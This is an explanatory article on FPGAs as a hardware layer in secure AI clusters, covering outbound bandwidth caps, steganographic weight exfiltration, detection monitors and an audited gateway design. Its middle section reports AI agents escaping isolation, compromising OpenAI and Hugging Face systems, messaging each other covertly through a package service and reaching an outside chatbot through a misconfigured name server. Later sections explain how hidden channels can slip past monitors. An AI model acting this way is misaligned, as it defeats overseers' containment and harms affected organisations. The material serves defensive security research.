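# Custom FPGAs as a hardware control layer in secure AI compute clusters

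## What an FPGA is and why an AI facility might put one on its wires

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after it is made. Xilinx, an American company now part of AMD, sold the first one in 1985. Engineers use FPGAs in telephone networks, radar and high-speed share trading, mostly for jobs that need a custom circuit but require too few chips, or change too often, to justify making a dedicated chip.

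An AI compute cluster is a group of servers, connected by fast networks, that train or run a large model together. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Some security researchers propose placing FPGAs on these clusters' cables, where they could cap, check or block the data passing through. The appeal is that an FPGA does not run the servers' software, so an intruder who takes over a server does not automatically control the FPGA. Much of this work is still at the design stage.

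### How the chip works

The core of an FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks, and the main part of each block is a lookup table. A lookup table with six inputs is a tiny memory with 64 one-bit entries, one for each combination of zeros and ones on the inputs. The inputs select an entry, which becomes the output. Depending on how the entries are filled, the table can compute any logical function of six inputs, such as "all six inputs are one" or "an odd number of inputs are one". Each block also has a flip-flop, a one-bit store that holds the result until the next tick of the chip's clock.

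Suppose an operator wants to allow packets to only one internet address. An address in the older IPv4 format has 32 bits. Six lookup tables together compare these bits with the permitted address, and a seventh outputs a one only if all six comparisons match. The chip may have a million or more such tables, and the comparison takes at most one clock tick, a few billionths of a second. A working filter needs a good deal of extra logic, for example to find the address inside the packet, but that logic is built from the same parts.

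Wires run between the blocks, with electronic switches where the wires meet, and which switches are closed determines which table feeds which. The chip also has blocks of ordinary memory, from a few megabits on small models to several hundred on large ones. A network filter uses this memory to hold a packet while the circuit checks it, or to keep a running count of bytes sent. Most large FPGAs also have fixed circuits for standard connections such as Ethernet.

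An engineer describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog. The chip vendor's software turns the description into table entries and switch settings, chooses a place on the grid for each piece, checks that signals will arrive in time, and writes the result to a configuration file called the bitstream. For a large design this can take many hours. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the chip reads the bitstream again at every power-up, usually from a flash memory beside it. If the owner has turned on the relevant protections, the chip first checks a digital signature or decrypts the file. An FPGA in the middle of a cable passes no data until loading finishes, which suits a security device because nothing gets through unchecked.

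### How it differs from a processor, an ASIC and a DPU

An operator could enforce the same one-address rule in other ways. It could run a firewall program on a processor. It could have a manufacturer make an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip with the rule's circuit permanently fixed in it. Or it could buy a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and packet-handling circuits. Cloud companies already use DPUs to enforce policy separately from the server.

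| Device | Who can change it | Timing | What an auditor has to examine | How the operator updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor running software | Anyone with administrator rights, or with a bug that gives them | Varies with caches, interrupts and other programs | Program, operating system, drivers and firmware, often tens of millions of lines | New software, in minutes |
| FPGA | Anyone who can reach its configuration port or flash memory and satisfy its signature check, if it has one | The same number of clock ticks each time, if the design stays on the chip | The design, which can be short, plus the vendor's tools and the chip | New bitstream: hours to build, usually seconds to load |
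| ASIC | Nobody after manufacture, apart from settings its designers left open | As regular as an FPGA and usually faster | The design, and whether the factory made that design | A new chip, often a year or more |
| DPU | Anyone with administrator rights on the card, and the vendor through firmware | Regular in its fixed circuits, variable in its processors | A second operating system, vendor firmware and the rules | New software or firmware, in minutes |

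The main reasons to use an FPGA are its regular timing and the ease of auditing it. Regular timing matters because a cap on outgoing data depends on an exact count, and because irregular delays between packets can carry hidden messages. Auditing is easier because a circuit with no processor has no instructions for an attacker to replace. A malformed packet may still trigger a design mistake, but it cannot make the circuit run a new program. Designers often put a small processor inside an FPGA for convenience, which removes much of this advantage.

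An FPGA is more vulnerable than an ASIC to unauthorized changes. The operator can reprogram it to correct a bad rule, but an intruder who reaches the configuration port can reprogram it too. Many commercial FPGA cards accept new bitstreams from the server they sit in, so whoever controls the server can reprogram the card. A security layer therefore needs a configuration path that the server cannot reach, such as a physical connector that staff use in person.

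In discussions of AI security, "custom FPGA" nearly always means an FPGA from a vendor's catalogue carrying a circuit that the operator designed or commissioned, often on a board that the operator also designed or commissioned. More rarely, it means an FPGA chip made to order. A catalogue FPGA with a custom circuit is not custom silicon, because it is physically the same as every other unit of that model and differs only in the contents of its memory. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) uses "custom silicon" for chips such as Google's tensor processing units, which are ASICs. An operator who configures an FPGA chooses the circuit but has no say in how the factory makes the chip, so the risk of tampering during manufacture remains.

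### Where the data goes

Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is open for public comment from July to September 2026. It divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access (the connection to outside networks) and management. The draft does not mention FPGAs, but it shows which cables matter.

In a training run, raw data enters from outside through a data transfer node, a gateway for bulk movement, and goes into storage. It then travels over a network to a host, the server whose ordinary processor and operating system run the job. The host sends it over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside a server, to the accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The accelerators constantly exchange partial results, over links such as NVIDIA's NVLink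 within a rack and over InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks. Engineers call this machine-to-machine flow east-west traffic. The cluster periodically writes a full copy of the model back to storage. When the model goes into service, users' requests arrive at an AI gateway in the access zone and the answers leave the same way. This flow across the outer boundary is north-south traffic.

A separate management network connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small processor that can restart the machine, change its startup settings and install firmware, regardless of what the main operating system is doing.

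The outer boundary is the easiest place to put an FPGA because few cables cross it and text answers need little bandwidth. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites can limit the data rate of their gateways. This would appeal to facilities aiming for the draft SL5 standard, which is meant to protect against the most capable states. However, a device at the boundary can't observe traffic between machines inside, so if a server relays another machine's data, the device receives only the relay's packets.

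The model travels between storage and the hosts as files. An FPGA on that link could compute a hash (a short mathematical fingerprint) of each passing file and cut the connection if the hash does not match an approved one. It could also encrypt the files so that the storage servers never hold a readable copy.

Speed becomes a problem closer to the accelerators. A full-width PCIe 5.0 slot carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, and a 400-gigabit network port carries 50. An FPGA on either has to keep up, or expensive accelerators sit idle. FPGAs probably can't be used on NVLink at all. Its protocol is proprietary, and on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation it carries 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, or eighteen times as much as the network port. An operator who puts FPGAs on the network ports would have to treat all the accelerators that share an NVLink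 connection as a single unit, with no FPGA controlling the traffic between them.

The management network is slow by comparison, so a modest FPGA could handle it, and the privileged access it carries makes it worth guarding. A facility may also have cables to other sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which joins data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model across them. A tight bandwidth cap on those cables would stop the training, so an FPGA there would more plausibly be used to encrypt the traffic.

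### Why not leave it to the servers

An intruder with full control of a server can delete its firewall rules, along with the logging that would have recorded the deletion. Reinstalling the operating system does not always help, because the startup code and the firmware on the BMC, network card and GPUs run underneath it. Guo and Tomlinson place firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, since malicious firmware has high privileges and can survive a new operating system or a new disk.

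In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, published research on what an attacker could do from there. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being visible to conventional security tools. The attacker does not need to retrain the model. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that a running model depends on software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input-output devices, and that a change in any of them could bias the results. A coding model might start choosing unsafe software components or weakening the checks that programs make on each other's certificates. Eclypsium considers the host the easiest target.

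Eclypsium sells tools that check firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, though NVIDIA's part in the work adds some credibility. An FPGA on the storage link could catch altered weights on their way to the host, but not a change that the host makes in memory afterwards. An FPGA on the outgoing cable would let the biased answers through, since they look like any other text. The research strongly supports distrusting the host, but it supports a control on the wires only for what can be observed there, such as where data is going and how much of it there is.

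Other work also suggests that attackers can take over host computers. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads certain memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. GPUThor bypassed the error correction on a GPU's memory and gained full control of the host. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card with a different type of memory from the stacks beside large training accelerators, so the result does not directly apply to them. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns of a remote attack that could plant a lasting backdoor in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers, giving the attacker control over all the software on the machine.

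Guo and Tomlinson recommend an alternative, confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data in an isolated area that the operating system and the data centre's staff cannot read. This protects a secret from the host, but it does less to stop a program with legitimate access to the secret from sending it elsewhere, because the isolated area does not control the cable. It also depends on the processor maker's hardware and firmware. Confidential computing and an FPGA on the wire cover different failures, so a careful operator might well want both.

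### What has to leave over a wire

The wires matter because someone could steal the model's weights over them. RAND, the American research organisation, defines weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because a terabyte-scale file cannot be memorised or passed on in conversation, and is hard to send out unnoticed. It lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as the routes by which weights could leave.

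A model's size alone gives it little protection from theft over a fast network. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which one 400-gigabit port can send in 40 seconds. A one-gigabit management port needs about four and a half hours, so a thief can still steal the model from a site that guards its main gateway but gives the management network an unguarded internet connection. A thief with physical access can also carry out a disk, which no device on the network will detect.

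Insiders have physical access and many of the passwords. An administrator who can change the firewall can also open it. An FPGA that can be reconfigured only by two people in a locked room would take that power away from any single administrator, but fixing a faulty rule would take longer.

Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, models that take actions by themselves, as insiders. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. According to a 日本時事新聞 news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that should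 have had no contact with each other exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service.

OpenAI rebuilt its isolation afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the goal that no single compromised workload or supporting service should be enough to open a path to the internet. It also reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Then, in September, an agent training on a task that involved search found another gap. It used a misconfigured name server (the service that translates internet names into addresses) to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped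 after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Most accounts date the incident to 20 September, but the Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September. The same story reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had since found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

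In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that the responsible way to train frontier models for now is without live internet access. Three layers enforce this: sandboxes that restrict what a model can touch, virtual machines that separate each job from the computer underneath, and a network and cloud boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI also continually uses its strongest models to attack these barriers. Even so, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that the company concedes it cannot guarantee that the barriers will hold against more capable models.

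OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central emergency stop that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the stop system itself goes down. That is fast for software across a whole research infrastructure, but a single fast port could send out a two-terabyte model in 40 seconds, and halting a model's output does not stop a file transfer already under way. A limit on traffic through the cable is already in force before anyone notices a problem.

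Whether an FPGA would have prevented the two escapes depends on its rules. A device that blocked all outgoing traffic would have stopped both. One with an exception for the package service would probably have let the July traffic through, and one with an exception for name lookups would probably have done the same in September, because in each case the packets came from a service that was allowed to send traffic outside. A bandwidth cap would not have helped in September, because a question to a chatbot takes a few hundred bytes, several billion times less than two terabytes of weights.

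## What a hardware cap on outbound data can guarantee

The simplest rule that a device on an outgoing cable can enforce is a cap on how many bits leave each second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such caps in 2024. If a company's normal traffic is small compared with its model's weights, it could set the cap so low that an intruder with full control of the servers would still need years to send out the weights. This approach suits some kinds of facility much better than others.

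### The SL5 draft standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the idea a requirement. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, and released version 0.1 in March 2026. It adds guidance to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and is designed to counter a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

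The draft puts all work on protected models inside the SL5 Network, an air-gapped network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold only the systems that need to read the weights, such as those for training, fine-tuning and running the model. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

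The cap applies to data leaving an enclave for the rest of the SL5 Network. Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", calls for hardware-enforced rate limiting, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". A thief who got past the cap would still have to get the data out of the air-gapped network. Anything too large for the cap, such as a copy of the model for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted physical media. That may rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging training updates daily by disk as a possible workaround, but call this speculative.

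SC-7(10) does not prescribe a type of device or a rate. The draft lists the bandwidth threshold among its open questions and leaves operators to choose one that fits the size of their model and the threat they face. It also states that the control assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that is false, operators need other controls.

### How a circuit enforces the limit

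An FPGA can enforce a cap with little more than a counter. The usual design is the token bucket, whose tokens are units of credit rather than text. For example, if a chip's clock ticks 100 million times a second and the circuit adds one bit of credit to the counter every thousand ticks, credit builds up at 100,000 bits per second. When a packet arrives, the circuit sends it if there is enough credit to cover its length, then subtracts that length from the counter. Otherwise the packet waits in a queue, and if the queue is full, the circuit drops it. The counter stops rising at a fixed ceiling, so a long idle period does not build up credit for a large burst. With r bits of credit per second and a ceiling of B bits, at most B + rt bits can leave in any period of t seconds.

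A fixed counter is simpler still. It counts the bytes sent since the start of the day and closes the link at a set limit, such as 1.08 gigabytes, which equals 100 kilobits per second over 24 hours. A thief could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, but would gain almost nothing over a month. A counter that never resets automatically would limit the total sent between staff reviews. For example, it could close the link after ten gigabytes and keep it closed until staff had reviewed what was sent.

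Both circuits read only the length of each packet, so they don't have to recognise an attack, and encrypting or disguising the data makes no difference. The server cannot raise the limit unless it can reload the bitstream. An intruder on the server can fill the queue and delay everyone else's data, but this does not change the outbound rate.

The guarantee holds only if the circuit counts every bit sent, including headers and padding, which can also carry data. Packet timing can carry a little more data, which a counter misses, and the usual remedy is to release packets on a fixed schedule. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the cluster. If 10,000 servers each had their own limit of 100 kilobits per second, together they could send a gigabit per second, or a terabyte in a little over two hours.

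A tight outbound cap also slows incoming data. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, typically sends back a short acknowledgement for every two packets it receives. If the cap limits those acknowledgements to 100 kilobits per second, data comes in at only about four megabits per second. An operator would need a separate one-way link to load large datasets.

An operator may not need an FPGA for a limit this low, since a link whose hardware cannot go any faster would do the same job. But with an FPGA, staff can change the rate later, and the same chip can also log, hash or filter the traffic.

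### How long a theft would take

The minimum time needed to send out a model is its size divided by the outbound rate. A one-terabyte model, which could hold a trillion parameters at one byte each, is eight trillion bits. Sending it at 100 kilobits per second would take at least 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years.

| Outbound rate | Where such a rate might occur | Time to send 1 TB |
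|---|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | Tight cap on a research enclave | 2.5 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | Looser cap on a research enclave | 93 days |
| 40 Mbit/s | Worst case for data hidden in the answers of a 200,000-GPU public service | 2.3 days |
| 3.4 Gbit/s | All the text from a 100,000-GPU public service, without packaging | 39 minutes |
| 40 GB/s | The same text with packaging | 25 seconds |

The figure of 40 gigabytes per second comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that generates 200 million tokens per second, a token being a word or part of a word. Chat services often send each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, including formatting such as the model's name and the time. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every GPU is busy and each message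 contains only one token.

Removing the packaging reduces the traffic, but not nearly enough for a cap to protect the model. Seventeen bits can pick out one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000, so the bare text needs about 3.4 gigabits per second. The cap would have to be at least that high to avoid cutting off customers, and at that rate the model could be sent out in under 40 minutes. In 2024 a commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* thought it reasonably likely that a company's total outflow would be similar in size to its weights. That now looks too optimistic for a large service, since the cluster that Cankaya and colleagues describe would send out about 37 terabytes of bare text a day, or 37 times the size of the model.

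Stronger compression could reduce legitimate traffic further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed the result to about 3 percent of the original size. A service of this size would still need 100 megabits per second or more, enough to send out a terabyte in under a day. They also tried a more radical method: a small model on the customer's side drafts an answer, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises it. Only the ten answers, or ten bits, have to cross the boundary. If answers average 500 tokens, the service could run on about four megabits per second, and stealing a terabyte would take 23 days.

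The quality is not good enough for that yet. Of the problems that the small model got wrong and a larger one got right, the method recovered 23 to 72 percent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Some of this improvement came from the small model correcting itself. When it answered its own questions without the large model's help, it did about as well on several benchmarks and slightly better on AIME, a mathematics competition.

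A cap suits a research enclave much better. At 17 bits per token, a cap of 100 kilobits per second allows about 5,900 tokens per second, enough for roughly a thousand people reading continuously. In the wasteful streaming format, the same cap would allow only about 60 tokens per second, so an operator would have to change the format first.

However, AI agents could use up that allowance quickly. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, where the protected models write experiments that run outside the enclave. If 10,000 agents each send out 50 tokens per second, they need 8.5 megabits per second and send a terabyte in 11 days. The draft suggests reducing this traffic by stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or exporting only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.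 These savings may determine whether a cap is practical for such a company.

### Smaller copies of the weights

All these times assume that the thief sends the full file. A company that runs a model needs a compressed copy to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far weights can be compressed under these looser requirements in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their method groups similar stretches of weights and replaces each stretch with a reference to a shared pattern. After decompression, they trained the model further to restore its performance.

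Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, where 16 is usual. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens of text, around 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was then only 1.6 percent lower than the original's. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the compressed file had kept most of the information that mattered for accuracy.

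Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression and say that 100-fold is possible. The evidence for 100-fold is weaker because it rests on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in Llama-3-70B, a larger model. They did not show that the compressed model still worked. The 16-fold figure is relative to a file with 16 bits per parameter, so a file that already uses 8 bits would shrink about sevenfold.

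Even so, an operator should base the cap on the compressed size, because 16-fold compression shortens a 93-day theft at one megabit per second to less than six days. Brown and colleagues also model the chance of getting caught. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p at 1 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a six-day theft succeeds 94 percent of the time. At 100 kilobits per second, the compressed theft takes 58 days and succeeds 56 percent of the time, while the uncompressed one takes two and a half years and almost always fails. A real defender's chances would vary from day to day, but a low cap clearly loses much of its value if nobody is monitoring for theft.

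A thief may also need only part of the file. Brown and colleagues assume that partial weights are worth far less than the whole. That seems right for a thief starting from nothing, but less convincing if the thief already has an earlier version or the company built its model on a public one. The valuable part may then be the difference between that model and the stolen one, which can be small. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, stores its changes in a separate file that is often only a few hundred megabytes. At 100 kilobits per second, a 100-megabyte file would take a little over two hours to send.

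### Data hidden in the model's answers

A public service has to send out answers, so an intruder who controls the server can hide the model's weights inside them. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one partly at random. The intruder can use these picks to encode data. When two tokens are about equally likely, for example, picking the first could stand for a zero and picking the second for a one. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with a customer account decodes it. This is called steganography, and a rate limiter cannot distinguish the altered answers from ordinary ones.

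*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the random choices a server makes as it writes an answer. A formula generates these choices from a number called the seed, so another machine with the same seed should make the same choices. The service logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server checks a random sample. The trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing it did.

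GPUs add numbers in varying order, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Without this variation, the check would expose every altered token. Rinberg and colleagues found that the variation left about 2 percent of tokens uncertain. The checker has to accept any token that rounding could explain, so the thief can still hide some data in the choice of tokens. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some point in the text, the thief can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero bits when k is one and one bit when k is two.

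The tests used 500 real chat prompts and open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide less than 0.5 percent of the information the tokens could otherwise carry, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit, and a real attack would probably achieve less. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is below one in a hundred in the paper's abstract but one in ten thousand in its list of contributions, a difference that matters a great deal for a service producing millions of tokens per second.

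The remaining leak, half a percent of 17 bits, is roughly 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens per second each would leak 40 megabits per second, or a terabyte in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy, the intruder controls every answer and the accomplices receive all of them. If the accomplices' accounts received only 1 percent of the answers, stealing a terabyte would take about 230 days.

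A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any single answer to stand out. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that combines evidence across many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λ(A − q) after each answer. Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. On honest traffic the score does not rise on average. The monitor averages several such scores, for stricter and looser kinds of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs, as long as the traffic and hardware stay similar to those used for calibration.

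Detection depended on whether the intruder knew the seed. Without it, the monitor detected the attack in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attack leaked 0.03 bits per token, and the monitor did not detect it within 250 answers in any run. On Qwen3-32B, however, the monitor always detected a slightly slower leak. A server that makes its own random choices needs the seed, so an intruder in full control of the server would probably have it. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU cluster would leak a terabyte in about eight days under the same worst-case assumptions.

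Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove the variation between runs in which a thief could hide data. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released code that does this for a large production model, reportedly with little loss of speed. To reproduce the computation, the checker would also need to know details such as which requests the server processed together.

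An FPGA cannot rerun a large language model, so it could not do this checking itself, but it could help keep the records. The scheme of Rinberg and colleagues requires that nobody can alter the logs and that no answer leaves without a matching prompt. Software on a compromised server cannot guarantee either condition. A device on the cable could record what passes through it, which is part of what Cankaya and colleagues propose for their Secure Gateway Device.

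### Secrets too small for a cap

A cap that delays a terabyte for years barely delays small files. A 256-bit encryption key passes through a limit of 100 kilobits per second in under three milliseconds. A 30-page description of a new training method, at about 3,000 characters per page, takes around seven seconds. Even the slow hidden channel of 0.03 bits per token can carry a key in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of moderate length. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method may slow the theft of weights enough but cannot protect small secrets. Thiergart and colleagues count research, software and the models' inputs and outputs among the assets that SL5 has to protect, so the cap protects only some of these assets.

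Leaked keys are an especially serious problem because large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks. A thief who steals or copies one of those disks has the whole model in encrypted form and needs only the key to read it, and the cap will not stop the key from leaving. The draft requires AI accelerators to keep their keys in storage that the host cannot read, which would make key theft harder. The disk keys would need similar protection.

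The draft relies on the building and its staff to stop thieves from carrying the weights out by hand. Entrances have two interlocking doors, only people with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

### Anthropic's egress limits

At least one AI company already limits outbound data to protect its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold Claude's weights. Most of the more than 100 new security controls follow established practice, but Anthropic calls the bandwidth controls more experimental.

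At first, the limits helped mostly with detection. To set them, staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which made unusual traffic easier to spot and block. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. It also described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, if those become necessary.

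Anthropic did not publish the rate or disclose whether ordinary software, network switches or dedicated hardware enforces it. A software limit would be the weakest of these, but it may have been adequate because the security standard that the controls support does not aim to stop state hackers who target the company specifically. Anthropic also requires outside partners that host its models to match a published list of controls, which includes multi-factor authentication, audit logging and penetration testing but not egress limits.

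## Design studies of a gateway at the cluster's edge

A rate cap limits how much data leaves a cluster but doesn't record what left. Two design studies from 2026 describe hardware at the cluster's edge that would do more, though neither design has been built. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would let an outside auditor check which jobs an AI data centre has run. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a whole facility to protect a model from a hostile state's hackers.

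### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device with a treaty in mind. If two rival countries agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other's data centres ran only declared work, but neither would want to reveal its models or its customers' conversations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to gather such evidence, including intercepting network traffic, building security features into AI chips and running whistleblower programmes. They outline a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the hardware-based methods until research has advanced a good deal.

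The assumed adversary is the data centre's operator, who controls every server in the building. The gateway sits on the north-south links and handles only traffic entering and leaving the cluster, so it cannot stop the operator from running a forbidden job. It is meant to make the results of such a job hard to get out unnoticed.

### What happens to a packet

A server at the cluster's boundary decrypts each customer's request. The gateway sits directly behind that server, so it normally handles readable data. The request then goes to a GPU server, which sends the answer back by the same route, often one token per packet.

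Each answer packet has a payload, which is the text and its formatting, and headers, which the network needs to deliver it. The sender can fill some header fields more or less freely, so a dishonest server can hide a message in them. For example, a server that opens a connection picks a port number for its own end from a range of about 28,000, so the choice can carry nearly 15 bits. The starting sequence number of a TCP connection can carry up to 32 more. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. It also zeroes any padding, the filler that brings a short packet up to the minimum length.

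The gateway then has to keep track of its changes, or the connection will break. TCP numbers bytes by counting up from the starting number. If a server starts at 1,000 and the gateway changes this to 5,000, the gateway must add 4,000 to the sequence number of every later packet in that direction and subtract 4,000 from every acknowledgement that comes back. It also has to translate the port numbers on replies.

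The gateway buffers packets and releases them on a fixed schedule to remove messages hidden in the gaps between them.

The gateway also hashes the payload and sends the hash to the auditor over a dedicated fibre, while the operator keeps the payload. If the auditor later asks about a hash, the operator must produce data that gives the same hash, so it cannot substitute an altered record. The answer continues to the boundary server, which encrypts it for the customer. That server is on the outer side of the gateway, so it can leak only what the gateway has already let through.

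Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. In that case the gateway hashes the encrypted payloads, and the operator stores the keys so that auditors can decrypt the payloads later.

The operator and the auditor have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. With one hash per packet, the auditor of the 100,000-GPU service described earlier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. A single hash per month would take almost no storage, but the operator would have to recompute a month's work to answer a single question.

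Hashing tokens one at a time would also reveal the answers to the auditor. There are only about 200,000 tokens, so if the formatting around them is predictable, the auditor can hash every possible token in advance and look up each hash as it arrives. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hardware as fast as a specialised Bitcoin-mining chip could guess plausible sequences of nearly seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

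### Coin flips and optical splitters

The auditor may suspect that the operator has rigged the gateway to let messages out, and the operator may suspect that the auditor has rigged it to copy secrets. It is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden weakness, so the design avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust.

Whoever chose the random numbers in the headers could hide a message in them, so the operator's and auditor's devices generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each device picks a number and sends the other a commitment, such as a hash of the number, which fixes the choice without revealing it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments. The shared result is the XOR of the two numbers, which has a one wherever their bits differ and a zero wherever they match. If the operator's device picks 1011 and the auditor's picks 0110,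 the result is 1101.

The result is random as long as at least one side chooses at random, and neither side can steer it, because each commits to its number before learning the other's. The side that reveals last could work out the result and refuse to continue, but the other side would notice. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and the gateway uses them strictly in order, so packets do not wait. Fixed values would also close the hidden channel, but outsiders could predict them and use them to hijack connections.

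To check the gateway's work, both sides need to receive exactly what it sends. A passive optical splitter makes this possible without electronics. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that both sides can inspect such a part under a microscope. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the operator from interfering with the auditor's line.

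A splitter on the auditor's fibre gives the operator a copy of every hash. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and if the two sets match, the auditor's chip has not hidden stolen data in them. The chip might still send a message by varying the timing or some property of the light, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the operator controls. A second splitter sends a copy of that device's output back to the auditor's chip, which can check that the operator has not altered a hash.

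A rigged chip could also produce a wrong hash on purpose. Cankaya counts each such fault as a one-bit leak and suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate. It is still unclear how a device should raise the alarm when the two sides disagree, since either state might try to block the signal.

### Which parts suit an FPGA

Hashing suits an FPGA because it repeats one fixed calculation and needs little memory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, that processes about 34 gigabits per second. Twelve copies would handle about 410 gigabits per second and use roughly 13 percent of the lookup tables on a mid-range chip. The 100,000-GPU service sends out at most 320 gigabits per second, so in principle one FPGA could hash all of its outgoing traffic.

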